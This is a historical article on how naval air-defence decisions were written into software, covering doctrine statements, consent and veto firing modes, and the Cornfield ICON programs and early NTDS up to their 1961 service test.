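# Engagement rules in software: the history of automated decision-making in naval combat systems

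## What a warship's combat system decides, and how rules enter its software

A warship's combat system is the set of sensors, computers, displays and weapons that its crew uses to find and fight targets. Since the 1950s, navies have written parts of their air-defence practice into the software of these systems. The programs rank approaching aircraft and missiles by danger, pair them with guns or interceptors, and in some settings fire with no further human action. Navies automated this work because crews have little time to respond. An anti-ship missile often flies a few metres above the sea and can arrive within a minute or two of coming into view. Navies have had to settle how much of the decision to shoot they would hand to a program and how many seconds this would save.

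### From radar echo to launch

Crews assemble the tactical picture and direct the ship's weapons in a compartment called the combat information centre (CIC). In *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, Bath (2020) sorts the combat system's equipment into components that detect, control and engage. "Control" here includes both judging what an object is and deciding whether to shoot at it.

Detection starts with a radar echo. Rain, land and waves also reflect radar, so the system waits for several echoes that one moving object could have produced. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) gives four echoes in seven looks as the normal requirement for many surveillance radars. The system then opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, course, speed, height and identity. Every later step uses only the track, so an error in it affects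 all of those steps.

Next the crew or the software has to identify the object. One tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Bath gives an airliner and a harmless piece of debris as examples of tracks that a ship should leave alone.

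Threat evaluation then ranks the targets by danger, and weapon assignment pairs them with weapons. The US Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the inputs to the ranking as the track's identity, course, speed, altitude and position relative to the defended zone. The pairing depends on which weapons can defeat the threat, how many remain and how well they are likely to work. The system must also predict where the target will be when an interceptor reaches it, and whether a launcher and often a guidance radar will be free when needed.

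After the ship fires, a person or the combat system has to assess the result. If the target is clearly gone, the ship can assign the weapons it was using to another track. If not, it shoots again. In a real attack, all these steps run at once for many tracks, and the schedule changes whenever a new track appears.

### Grease pencil and voice radio

In 1945 people did nearly all of this by hand. Boslaugh, a retired US Navy captain who worked in the office that built the fleet's first tactical computer system, describes the routine in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*. Sailors picked echoes off a radar screen, marked them on a plotting table and worked out course and speed from successive marks. Others copied the tracks in yellow grease pencil onto a large sheet of edge-lit plexiglass, writing backwards so that the officers on the other side could read them. No single ship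 could follow every raid, so each took a pie-shaped sector of the sky and reported its tracks to the others by voice radio.

The method worked through the great air battles of the Pacific war, though one massed kamikaze attack nearly overwhelmed the plotters. In October 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the wartime Chief of Naval Operations, wrote to the navy's technical bureaus that the display of information was "slow, complicated and incomplete" and that crews could handle only a few raids at a time. Jet aircraft, almost twice as fast as their wartime predecessors, made the problem worse.

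In exercises in 1948, the Royal Navy found that its teams could plot about 12 simultaneous raids and assign guns or fighters to them. Above 20 the organisation broke down, and neither experience nor extra people prevented this. In 1950 the US Navy sent fast aircraft at its own ships from all directions, then compared the attack plan with the crews' records. A quarter of the attackers had not been recorded by any CIC. Crews assigned a gun or a fighter to only about 75 per cent of those they did plot, or about 56 per cent of all the attackers. That left roughly 44 per cent unopposed, which Boslaugh rounds to half. He takes the figures from a 1991 book about Aegis cruisers rather than the exercise reports, so they are best treated as approximate. Still, in both navies the radars supplied plenty of data, but the crews could not pass it along fast enough.

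According to Graf's (1964) *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System*, a history of that first US system, a computer could evaluate threats and assign weapons as long as someone could set out strict rules for the task and store them in its memory. Project Cornfield, a University of Illinois study, had begun looking for such rules in the 1950s. But much of what a naval officer knows about when to shoot does not take the form of strict rules.

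### Orders, doctrine and code

Three kinds of rule bear on a decision to fire, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority that set when a ship may use force. They reflect politics and law as much as weaponry, and a government may loosen or tighten them overnight. Tactical doctrine is a navy's agreed way of fighting. It covers which weapon to use against which threat, when, and on whose authority, and is passed on through publications, training and habit. A doctrine statement is a condition-and-action rule in the combat system's software, which the crew can set and switch on or off. An invented example is a rule that assigns a short-range missile to any track that is closing on the ship at more than 250 metres per second, is below 100 metres and within 20 kilometres, and gives no IFF reply. Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers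 and destroyers, uses statements of this general form.

All three appear in a scenario in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely 2001). SSDS, the Ship Self-Defense System, is the US Navy's combat system for carriers and amphibious ships. The scenario is fictional, adapted from a planning document. Three amphibious ships lie off a tense coast under highly restrictive rules of engagement, which shrink the space in which they can fight. Their commander has made each ship practise its quick-reaction air defence, which is tactical doctrine. Earlier that evening, the tactical action officers, the watch officers in charge of the ships' weapons, entered doctrine statements into the software as "local self-defense doctrine". They wrote these statements with the commander's instructions and their own knowledge of the threat in mind.

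So the orders reach the software only after people on board translate them. An order to fire only in self-defence doesn't specify a speed or range, so somebody has to supply them. If the rules of engagement tighten at noon and nobody edits the statements in the software, it will keep applying the morning's version and violate the new orders, even though it is working as programmed.

The US Navy uses "doctrine" for both the plan and the code. In *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, supervisors develop "ships doctrine" on paper after reading what their equipment can and cannot do. The same document describes a "doctrine management function" through which the crew enters doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Bath uses the word only in the software sense, for the rules that determine how the system responds to sensor data. From here on, "doctrine statement" means the code.

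### What software measures in place of intent

Rules of engagement commonly allow a commander to fire on someone who shows hostile intent, meaning that an attack appears imminent. No sensor measures intent, so whoever writes a doctrine statement for the program relies on measurable signs that a radar or receiver can report, such as speed, range, heading, altitude and the IFF reply.

*Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher, reports a series of studies of US Navy air-defence personnel, who had on average three and a half years of such work at sea. Together, the participants used 18 cues to assess the threat from an aircraft, though each person typically used between 6 and 13. The six that weighed most were, in order, the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, whether it was near a commercial air route, and its radar emissions. Speed, course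 and range ranked lower.

That order is awkward for the software because experienced people did not look first at the quantities a radar measures best. Origin and intelligence reports are context, and Bath writes that combat systems in 2020 still did little to combine context numerically with the ship's own sensor data.

Liebhaber and Feher also describe a rule-based program that imitates the participants. It starts from a template for a type of aircraft, such as an airliner, with a baseline threat rating and a range of expected behaviour. It adjusts the rating on a scale from 1 to 7 as data come in. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program's scores correlated at 0.708 with the ratings of 17 experienced officers, so they accounted for about half of the variation in those ratings. This is respectable, and within the spread among the officers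 themselves. But the test measured only agreement with the officers' opinions, so it could not show whether the officers or the program were right about what an aircraft was going to do.

When the data conflicted with their first idea of an aircraft, the participants kept their template and made the data fit. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, they offered an explanation for it. A person who confirms the machine's choice therefore does not necessarily supply the judgment of intent that the machine lacks.

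An opponent can also manipulate the stand-ins. Whitely observes that an attacker can hide in ordinary air traffic. In his scenario, the rogue aircraft counts as "unknown, assumed friendly" while it flies among airliners and as "unknown, assumed hostile" once it leaves their traffic pattern. The label changes to "positive hostile" only when missiles separate from the aircraft, by which time the ships are under attack.

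### Consent, veto and the seconds available

The engagement mode sets which steps the system performs alone and which need a person. Under consent, the system fires only after a person approves, for example by pressing a firing key. Under veto, it fires unless a person stops it. SSDS offers roughly this choice. According to the US Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, SSDS displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. Navy documents usually call the two settings semi-automatic and automatic. These terms do not match consent and veto exactly, because a person has a veto in automatic mode only if they have time to notice that the system is about to fire and a way to stop it.

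A false track is one with no real object behind it. It takes up some of an operator's attention when the system needs consent to fire, but it can lead to a missile launch when the operator has only a veto. Thomas and colleagues therefore require the average time between false engagements to be "many, many years". Their software gives each new track a score, the base-10 logarithm of the expected hours between false tracks in similar conditions. A score of 3 means a false track about every six weeks, and a score of 5 means one about every eleven years. If the score is too low for automatic fire, the software waits for further echoes to raise it, which delays firing even when no operator is involved.

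How much time there is depends mostly on the curve of the Earth. The figures below are illustrative and describe no particular ship. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar first sees a target over the horizon is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height).

The constant treats the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* gives this as the usual allowance for the atmosphere's effect on radar waves. On this basis, an antenna 20 metres high can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres away. Some weather carries the waves further, and clutter can shorten the useful range.

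Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 800 metres per second. The interceptor takes 6.25 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, so the ship must launch it at least 6.25 seconds before the missile reaches that range. Suppose too that the radar turns once every 6 seconds and needs echoes from four turns in a row to open a track. If the first echo arrives the moment the missile appears, the fourth comes 18 seconds later.

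| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From appearance to the 5 km mark | 75.5 | 28.3 |
| From appearance to the last useful launch | 69 | 22 |
| Left after four echoes | 51 | 4 |
| Left after a further 10 seconds for a person to confirm | 41 | none |

Every second a person spends on confirmation reduces the time left before the last launch. A crew has time to confirm against the slower missile, but against the faster one fewer than ten seconds remain, which is too short. Better tracking can recover some of that time. Thomas and colleagues describe radars that measure a target's closing speed directly and can open a track on two echoes. In the example, this saves 12 seconds, enough for a person to confirm with about 6 seconds to spare.

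Waiting for confirmation can also deprive the ship of its second shot. If tracking took no time, an interceptor launched the instant the fast missile appeared would meet it 13.8 kilometres out after about 17 seconds, leaving nearly 5 seconds to see a miss and fire again. If that first launch were delayed by ten seconds, the result would arrive just after the last useful launch time. Bath gives the chance of stopping all *N* attackers as [1 − (1 − *P*)^*L*]^*N*, where each attacker faces *L* independent shots and each shot kills with probability *P*. With five attackers and *P* at 0.7, one shot at each gives a 17 per cent chance of stopping them all, and two shots at each give 62 per cent. The formula overstates the benefit of a second shot from the same kind of weapon, since whatever defeated the first interceptor may defeat the next.

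## The first tactical decision programs: Project Cornfield, 1951 to 1960

Project Cornfield grew out of a study of unreliable equipment. In the autumn of 1950 Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois then advising the Defense Department, and the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that military control systems broke down too easily and could do too few things. They recommended redundancy, so that a system could keep working when one part failed. A faculty group spent several months on the problem and formed the Control Systems Laboratory in February 1951. According to *Computer Control of Tactical Aircraft* (Lazarus, 1952), this work led them to computers because a system with many redundant parts needs a device that can coordinate them and make decisions. The university had built such a device for the US Army, a general-purpose computer called Ordvac.

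The laboratory tried the idea on guiding large numbers of aircraft, because the people doing this work became overloaded. Adding people helps only while they can still coordinate with one another, and the Royal Navy's plotters had reached that limit in 1948.

The first trial involved one simulated aircraft. A "pilot" turned two controls to move a false echo across a radar screen, Ordvac worked out a heading from the echo, and someone read the printed result aloud to the pilot. The laboratory also considered how to handle a controller changing the plan partway through. Lazarus's answer was to let the controller alter any word in the computer's memory.

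The naval version came in 1953, when A. T. Nordsieck of the laboratory proposed an air-defence system in which machines would open and maintain the tracks. *Evaluation of the ICON I (JNS) Control Program* (Murray, 1957) describes the argument that followed, which was that automatic tracking would produce more tracks than people could act on, so the fleet would need automatic control as well. In the laboratory's model of such a system, radar data from two sites went to a special-purpose computer called TASC, which built the tracks. TASC sent the resulting picture simultaneously to 19-inch displays for the human staff and to ILLIAC, the university's general-purpose computer, which ran the program that chose the weapons.

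Other projects of the period concentrated on storing and sharing the tactical picture. According to Graf, the British developed the Comprehensive Display System in 1951 and 1952 with analog circuits, and the US Navy bought one to test at Norfolk, Virginia. It could handle few targets, and adding capacity made it more complicated, so the Americans never adopted it. The US Naval Research Laboratory built its own analog Electronic Data System between 1951 and 1956. Operators updated its tracks by hand, and a target entered at one display appeared on the others. The system lacked the accuracy the navy wanted and never entered service.

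### How ICON I chose a target and a weapon

In the summer of 1955, J. N. Snyder and L. D. Fosdick wrote the first Cornfield control program, which the laboratory later named ICON I. It scored threats, assigned weapons and worked out steering instructions for aircraft. It could direct up to 128 friendly ships, submarines and aircraft against "hostile or unidentified objects", and it had to fit into a memory of 1,024 words.

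The threat score was a weighted sum. In words, it was

threat = *a* × time since first observed + *b* × closeness to the nearest protected ship + *c* × closing speed on that ship + an operator's addition.

The staff chose the weights *a*, *b* and *c* in advance. The operator could add to the score based on the strength of the echo, the number of aircraft in the raid or outside intelligence. When the total reached a preset threshold, ICON I assigned a weapon and stopped calculating that target's threat until the pairing ended. The score therefore determined only whether and when to respond, and Murray would have preferred to treat it as part of weapon assignment.

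The terms are added together, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. With some weights, a slow aircraft could reach the threshold just by staying on the radar long enough. The score has no separate term for identity. The cues that mattered most to the officers in Liebhaber and Feher's much later studies, such as an aircraft's origin, could affect ICON I's score only if a person entered them.

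Once a target had crossed the threshold, ILLIAC searched through every available weapon and kept the best of each of four types: fighters already on patrol, fighters on the carrier's deck, long-range Talos anti-aircraft missiles, and "guns", which could also represent shorter-range missiles. To choose among the four, it calculated a figure of merit for each by multiplying a preset weight for that type of weapon by a function of its distance from the target. The staff had to set these weights so that two weapons scored equally at the distances where they were equally useful.

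Murray works through the settings for an imaginary task group. A carrier has two support ships close by, each with Talos missiles that reach 100 miles. Screening ships, spaced about 30 miles apart, form a ring around them at 50 miles and carry missiles that reach 20 miles. Fighters patrol on a circle 80 miles from the carrier.

Suppose a bomber is 130 miles out and flying straight at the carrier. Murray reckons that a Talos launched now could hit it at 100 miles. The bomber has 30 miles to fly to that point, so a patrol fighter of the same speed can meet it there if the fighter, too, is 30 miles from the point. The carrier, the fighter and the meeting point then form a triangle with sides of 80, 100 and 30 miles. The angle at the carrier follows from the law of cosines:

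cos θ = (80² + 100² − 30²) / (2 × 80 × 100) ≈ 0.969, so θ ≈ 14.4°.

The same angle gives the distance *D* between the fighter and the bomber:

*D*² = 80² + 130² − 2 × 80 × 130 × cos θ ≈ 3,150, so *D* ≈ 56 miles.

A fighter 56 miles from the bomber is therefore as good a choice as a Talos ship 130 miles from it. If the fighter is closer than 56 miles, it should intercept the bomber, and if it is farther away, the ship should use a missile. Murray tries a second case, in which the bomber's path only touches the edge of the 100-mile circle, and again gets about 56 miles.

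The missile figures in this comparison are less reliable. To meet the bomber at 100 miles, the Talos must fly 100 miles while the bomber flies 30, so it must be more than three times as fast. Murray gives it only twice the bomber's speed. At that speed they would meet about 87 miles out, and a fighter up to 72 miles from the bomber could do at least as well. His weights would then sometimes assign the target to a missile when a fighter could have reached it sooner. ICON I had no check for this, because its choice depended entirely on the numbers the staff had supplied.

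During its search for a weapon, ICON I did not have enough memory to calculate where each one would meet the target and compare the results directly. It even approximated distances, by taking the longer of the east-west and north-south separations and adding half the shorter. For a target 100 miles east and 50 miles north, this gives 125 miles, when the true distance is about 112.

The steering calculation involved similar compromises. *Fast Collision Course Vectoring* (McCall and Peabody, 1958) gives ILLIAC's multiplication time as about 700 microseconds and compares eight ways of calculating a fighter's course to its target. The most accurate took up to 23.7 milliseconds and gave a heading within about a third of a degree for targets met at moderate angles. The quickest took 13.5 milliseconds but could be wrong by 10 degrees. McCall and Peabody thought some loss of accuracy was acceptable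 because the radar data were crude anyway and the computer also had to score threats and direct other fighters between commands.

### One bomber and at least six human actions

From the summer of 1956 the laboratory tested ICON I in war games. Murray found the program's behaviour so predictable that he could evaluate most of it on paper. He started with a single bomber approaching the imaginary task group.

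The bomber's score reaches the threshold at about 200 miles, and ICON I assigns the nearer of two fighter patrols, which meets the bomber at about 140 miles. If the fighters miss, ICON I takes no further action on its own because it has stopped scoring the bomber. The staff must learn of the miss from the fighters, change the fighters' status from intercepting to patrolling, and reset the bomber's threat score to the threshold before ICON I searches for another weapon.

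ICON I's options depend on whether anyone has planned ahead. If nobody has sent up a replacement patrol, ICON I may choose a fighter from the carrier's deck, which meets the bomber at 70 miles, too late to use Talos afterwards. If somebody launched a replacement when the first patrol left its station, those fighters are already 60 miles out and can meet the bomber at 100 miles, which leaves time for a Talos shot as well.

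Murray counts at least six human operations by the time the bomber reaches the screening ships' missiles. He lists two likely sequences, of seven and nine steps. In the seven-step sequence, the staff post the patrols, then identify them on the display and make voice contact. They notice the first miss and trigger a new assignment, identify and contact the second fighter, and send the first patrol back to its station. They then notice the second miss and trigger a third assignment, and finally send the second fighter home.

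Even so, a single bomber poses little danger. Murray gives each shot a 0.63 chance of a kill, which he calls a reasonable guess rather than the performance of any real missile. Three missile shots from the screen would leave the bomber about a 5 per cent chance of survival, and two earlier fighter attacks would reduce this to below 1 per cent. But these figures assume that the staff carry out their steps correctly and on time. A good result in a war game could therefore owe as much to the crew as to the program, which is one reason Murray preferred to evaluate ICON I on paper.

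He concludes that ICON I could do no better than the best manual system against one intruder. It could still help a crew by quickly calculating what people would otherwise estimate. It could also guarantee that the ships carried out a set of tactics as planned, provided the crew gave it timely support.

### Four faults and two causes

ICON I did worst against many aircraft at once, which is when an automatic system would be most valuable, because people can no longer keep up with the calculations and bookkeeping.

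Three of the program's faults appeared in a simple game that H. W. Sinaiko and E. P. Buckley had studied at the Naval Research Laboratory. Three fighters, evenly spaced on a circle with a 30-mile radius, defended a small area against up to six aircraft, no more than three of which could persistently try to get through. The rules kept the human staff from changing most of ILLIAC's assignments, so that the results would reflect the program's own choices.

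The first fault was crossed assignments. Two fighters might each be chasing the target that the other could reach sooner, and ICON I could not swap their targets. The second was vulnerability to decoys. An aircraft could fly towards the defended area until ICON I sent a fighter after it, then turn aside and draw the fighter away. The third was poor sequencing. A fighter can sometimes fly down a line of bombers and attack one after another, but ICON I did nothing to arrange this.

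The fourth fault, the lack of coordination between weapons, appears in a larger example with the imaginary task group. A lone aircraft approaches from the northeast, and ICON I commits one of the two patrols to it. Six bombers then appear in the northwest, flying about eight miles apart, with six more behind them. Three of the leading bombers are heading for a part of the screen covered by a single ship, which can engage two aircraft at a time. The ship can take three shots at each of the first two, so each has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through. It can turn to the third only after shooting down one of the first two, and by then it has time for two shots at most, which leaves the third about a 13 per cent chance. On average 0.23 bombers get past the ship, compared with 0.15 if it could fire three times at each.

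A controller who could see the whole raid would leave the lone aircraft to the missile ships, recall the patrol from the northeast, and send both patrols against the three bombers so that fewer reached the overloaded ship. ICON I had no measure of how closely the bombers were bunched, so which one a patrol attacked was largely chance. It also could not coordinate two neighbouring ships when a bomber flew through the area that both covered.

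Murray traces all four faults to two properties of the program. ICON I could never undo an action, so a fighter kept chasing a decoy that had stopped being a threat. It could also consider only one target and one weapon at a time, which explains the missed sequences and the overloaded ship, since both depend on how several targets lie in relation to one another. Crossed assignments involve both properties, because to correct them the program would have had to compare two pairings and then break them.

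Letting the program change assignments would not be enough to fix this. Murray warns that a program that reconsiders its choices may become unstable. If two pairings are almost equally good, a small radar error can reverse their ranking, and the computer may send a fighter back and forth between the targets until it has missed both. He suggests that a special guarding assignment, similar to a defensive shift in American football, might also help against decoys.

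### Programming as a test of doctrine

The laboratory was trying to automate tactics that nobody had fully written down. Murray observes that if it had had an excellent, detailed tactical doctrine, it could have written an excellent program immediately. Instead it had to write a program that seemed reasonable, test it in difficult situations and compare its behaviour with the best that the weapons could physically achieve. Each failure pointed to a gap in the doctrine as well as in the code. A human commander would probably recall a fighter from a decoy without a written rule, so the gap could go unnoticed until someone had to program the decision.

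This method depends on who judges the result. Murray writes that researchers in this field could rarely count on help from experienced tacticians. He was still optimistic, because he regarded tactics as a branch of game theory for which even a layman might have some aptitude. That may be fair for the geometry of interception, which makes up most of his examples. It is less convincing for judging what an unknown aircraft intends to do, which none of his examples involve. By 1957 the laboratory had begun to define terms such as "threat" more carefully, two years after Snyder and Fosdick had written a formula for threat.

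Murray called ICON I a first demonstration that automatic tactical control was feasible, but he did not think it was fit for operational use. A program that needs six or more human actions for each bomber cannot help much when there are thirty. He wanted later programs to stop depending on people early in their development.

However, he wanted people to remain in command. As long as men were responsible for military action, he argued, they had to be able to direct the computer during a battle. He therefore wanted machines that would "work efficiently with or without humans". A busy crew could leave such a machine to run on its own, and could step in when they disagreed with its decisions or had information it lacked.

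ICON I already let the staff anticipate or countermand most of its actions by changing either the track data that ILLIAC received or the parameters and orders in the program. Murray objected that too many kinds of intervention required changing the program. Lazarus had proposed in 1952 that a controller should be able to rewrite the memory word by word, and five years of work had shown how awkward that would be in a battle. Murray recommended pointers and other simple controls that would let people correct an identification or delete a track quickly, even though these would make the equipment larger and more complex.

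### ICON II without human hands

The laboratory had already written a second program, ICON II, to study how a computer might reassess its assignments. It controlled only interceptor aircraft, but it could withdraw one from a target and send it elsewhere. This ability addressed the second of ICON I's two basic limitations.

In 1958 the laboratory ran the ARTFUL experiment, which measured Cornfield's performance under varying degrees of human intervention. Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960) report in *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* that the system generally performed very well, whether it ran fully automatically or with some human help. This met Murray's request for a program that no longer needed constant attention.

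There are two reasons to be careful with this finding. First, ARTFUL's heavy load was an attack with 22 targets, which Sinaiko and Shpiner later used as their light load. People may have had little to add because the computer was not under much strain. Second, the experiment relied on four runs under each condition being enough. Sinaiko and Shpiner tested this assumption only for the automatic mode. They warn that learning, boredom, fatigue and motivation could make human crews' results vary more, so a fair test of them would need more runs. The automatic half of the ARTFUL comparison therefore has better support than the human half. A later experiment, CAREFUL, relied on the same assumption and used two target loads, the heavier with 60 aircraft.

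ARTFUL also left open whether the good results depended on the particular attack or on how the laboratory had placed the interceptors. Sinaiko and Shpiner spent 15 months on these questions and made nearly 300 runs, all "untouched-by-human-hands". ICON II scored the threats, chose the interceptors, steered them to their targets and sent them back to their stations, with no human consent required and no veto possible.

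The main experiment simulated 30-minute attacks by 22, 29 or 37 targets flying at 300 to 650 knots. Three to six interceptors defended a circular area 20 miles across, and the system's radar had a range of 125 miles. If not intercepted, 10 targets would enter the defended area in the light attack, 13 in the moderate one and 17 in the heavy one.

The interceptors started in one of two arrangements. In the symmetrical defence, they were evenly spaced on a circle 30 miles from the centre. In the defence in depth, one interceptor stayed over the centre, and ICON II could use it only when that interceptor could make the kill within 20 miles. Each combination was run four times, for a total of 96 runs.

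| Interceptors | Killed, 22 targets | Killed, 29 targets | Killed, 37 targets | Penetrations per run, symmetrical | Penetrations per run, in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 62% | 57% | 2.8 | about 1.25 |
| 4 | 77% | 77% | 69% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 86% | about 85% | about 82% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 91% | 87% | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The kill percentages combine both arrangements, and the penetrations are averages over the three attacks. Sinaiko and Shpiner's breakdown gives 0.6 penetrations for three interceptors in depth, but the figure would have to be about 1.25 to match their overall averages.

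Increasing the number of interceptors from three to six raised the share of targets killed by 28 percentage points in the heavy attack, compared with 23 in the light one. It also increased the average distance at which ICON II made its kills from 31.6 miles to 41.9.

Holding one interceptor back reduced the number of kills, but it also reduced the number of bombers that got through. The defence in depth shot down an average of 21.6 targets per run and let through 0.39 bombers, while the symmetrical defence shot down 23.3 and let through 1.19. The interceptors on the outer circle often spent their time on aircraft that would never have reached the protected area, while the one in the centre remained available for those that would.

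ICON II could now change assignments, and it did so in these runs. With five interceptors, it made about 29 assignments per run in the light attack, or roughly one and a half per kill, and about 68 in the heavy attack, or more than two per kill. Sinaiko and Shpiner think that the computer was probably comparing more possible pairings. Their averages do not show how many of the changes were useful and how many were the back-and-forth switching that Murray had feared.

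Six interceptors no longer stopped every aircraft when the attack was heavier. In another experiment, 60 aircraft attacked in three waves of 20 at 400 to 800 knots, all heading for the protected area. Over ten runs, an average of 18.9, or nearly a third, got past six interceptors in the symmetrical arrangement. The last wave flew straight in from all directions, and almost half of it got through. Sinaiko and Shpiner ran this experiment to check that four runs gave much the same averages as ten, and they draw no tactical conclusion from the penetrations. But the result shows that the program could be overwhelmed even when it could reassign its weapons and had twice as many interceptors as the smallest defence in the main experiment.

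### What the simulations left out

All the targets produced strong radar signals and there was no background noise, so the program did not have to handle weak echoes or false tracks. These are most dangerous when a system acts without a person's approval.

The simulation also made interception easy. ILLIAC counted a kill whenever an interceptor came within five miles of its target, whereas Murray had given each shot only a 63 per cent chance. After a kill, the computer removed the target from the tracks at once, so the program never had to assess the result of an attack. The targets followed courses that the laboratory had prepared on tape, so they could not adapt to the defence as a human attacker might. This matters for decoys in particular, because the simulation had no equivalent of the enemy coordinator in the earlier games with ICON I, who could plan an attack around the program's weaknesses.

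Sinaiko and Shpiner do not discuss aircraft of doubtful identity. Their scripts contain targets and interceptors but mention no airliners, lost friendly aircraft or tracks that might be either. In each attack of the main experiment, more than half the targets were not going to enter the protected area, yet shooting them down counted towards the kill total. Counting them is reasonable if every target is known to be an enemy. Under rules of engagement that allow force only in self-defence, some of those kills could have been unlawful attacks. The experiments measured how well a computer could allocate interceptors once someone else had decided which aircraft they were allowed to attack.

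Cornfield's design did not go to sea. Computers of the time used vacuum tubes and were too large to put on every ship, so the project proposed a "master ship" full of electronics. The other ships would send it their radar data, and it would send back instructions. According to Graf, the navy rejected this plan because a ship could not use the system by itself. The laboratory helped with technical problems in the fleet system that followed, the Naval Tactical Data System, which had to work on a single ship as well as across a group.

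## Computers that recommended and officers who fired: the Naval Tactical Data System, 1954 to 1975

In 1954 the US Defense Department ordered a six-month study of how the army, navy and air force could defend North America together against air attack. About 100 civilian and military specialists worked on the study, Project Lamplight, under the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The laboratory was also developing SAGE, a network of air-defence centres on land with enormous vacuum-tube computers, and the study was supposed to consider how to extend SAGE to ships. By February 1955 it had hardly begun that work. Commander Irvin McNally, the navy's project officer, complained to the study's director, who invited him to write up his own ideas.

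Boslaugh recounts in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System* that McNally's answer filled 15 typewritten pages. McNally had visited SAGE sites and knew that computers that size would need a special command ship, like Cornfield's "master ship". An enemy would attack it first, and its loss would leave the rest of the force blind. McNally wanted a computer on every major ship, from guided missile frigates (then almost as large as cruisers) up. He thought transistors could shrink the machine to the size of a large refrigerator. Jerrold Zacharias, the senior MIT representative, told him that one of them had to be wrong, but endorsed the paper.

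Each ship would hold 1,000 tracks, which the navy later cut to 250. Its computers would rank every hostile or unidentified target by danger and recommend a weapon for each, either a particular fighter or a gun or missile system on a particular ship. A radio data link would pass tracks between the ships automatically, so all the crews would see the same picture. When someone assigned a weapon to a target, a line joining the two would appear on every ship's radar screens.

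Graf, who interviewed the participants for his 1964 case study, gives McNally's paper less prominence than Boslaugh does. He describes the Lamplight report on a fleet data system as philosophical rather than a specification. It recommended installing the analog Electronic Data System as a stopgap and then developing a digital system. Graf also lists Cornfield and Project Cosmos, a Bell Telephone Laboratories study of naval communications and data processing, among the forerunners. Boslaugh relies heavily on letters and interviews that his former colleagues gave him some 25 to 35 years later. Both accounts can be right if McNally's paper was more specific than the Lamplight report, but Boslaugh's makes the system look more like one man's invention.

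### Programs that would keep changing

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, asked for more detail. In the summer of 1955 McNally wrote the technical requirements with Commander Edward Svendsen, who was then building a transistorised computer for the navy's codebreakers. Svendsen consulted most of the country's leading computer designers, and most recommended a special-purpose machine with its program wired into the circuits, because it could fetch its instructions almost instantly.

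Changing the program of a wired machine would have meant physically altering it. McNally and Svendsen expected to change the programs constantly as the system developed, so they chose general-purpose computers that held their instructions in memory, where a new program could replace the old one. Graf gives the same reason and adds that a wired machine would have made the whole system obsolete when tactics changed. Svendsen estimated the speed and memory the programs would need and then doubled both, which he later said was just as well.

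The choice also let programmers ashore change how every ship ranked its threats and send out the revised program on tape. The navy set up a Fleet Computer Programming Center in San Diego to maintain the programs. Crews could correct the data and choose which functions to use, but the programmers wrote the threat-ranking rules.

McNally and Svendsen wanted the computers to take over the repetitive work of the plotting teams and to support officers' judgment rather than replace it. The system would point out the most dangerous attackers and suggest who should engage them, but, as Boslaugh puts it, it "would not pull the firing key of a missile system". An officer directing a fighter could use it to try out several interception courses on the screen before choosing one.

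This limit also gave the project an answer to the many officers who thought they would be taking orders from a robot. According to Graf, some saw the system as a threat to the "divine right of command", and an informal survey of seagoing officers early in the project found 20 against it for every one in favour. Any ship could act as the data link's control station, which assigned addresses to the others on the link. Some senior officers disliked the idea of a frigate's captain doing this, because they equated controlling the link with commanding the task force. McNally and Svendsen kept the requirement that any ship be able to do it.

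### From a recommendation to a launch

The threat evaluation and weapon assignment program in the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) depended on several operators. A sailor at an input console picked out an echo on the radar screen and pressed a button to send its position to the computer, repeating this as the target moved. Other operators entered the target's height and identity and the size of the raid. The computer calculated the target's course and speed. Other ships sent tracks over the data link, along with the state of their weapons and the targets they were already engaging.

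The program used this information to rank the tracks and recommend a weapon. The officer saw symbols on the radar screen marking each track as friendly, hostile or unidentified, and could call up a track's course, speed and altitude on a separate readout. The officer could then accept the recommendation, choose another weapon, or enter new information and run the program again. Boslaugh describes what the officers saw but does not give the weights that the program attached to speed, range or identity.

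Cornfield had shown how hard it was to write such rules when nobody had set out the tactics in detail. Lieutenant Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh, who managed the displays for the NTDS project, was one of the main people behind a committee of university laboratories, contractors and navy bureaus that studied the problem. The navy also trained about 20 officers and chief petty officers as programmers. In 1960 they joined the programming team at Remington Rand Univac, which built the computers, and helped make the programs fit naval practice.

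In the first ships, once a recommendation was accepted, the NTDS computer sent the target's position to a separate weapons direction system. That system had five consoles of its own and an analog computer that usually held eight targets. One operator there assigned the target to a missile or gun fire-control system, whose radar then had to find it. Another operator, the engagement controller, loaded the launcher and fired.

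### The service test

By May 1961 shipyards were installing NTDS on three ships, and the Pacific Fleet's senior staff were worried about getting them back on time. Boslaugh, in *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*, describes how Stoutenburgh flew to Hawaii to answer their questions. Reliability experts had told them that such a complex system could run only a few minutes before something broke. Others had warned that NTDS ships could not work with conventional ones, and that a computer failure would put the whole CIC out of action. Stoutenburgh replied that technicians usually repaired the rare failures in about 15 minutes. If the computers stopped, the consoles would still work as ordinary radar screens, and the ships would keep their plotting boards and voice radios.

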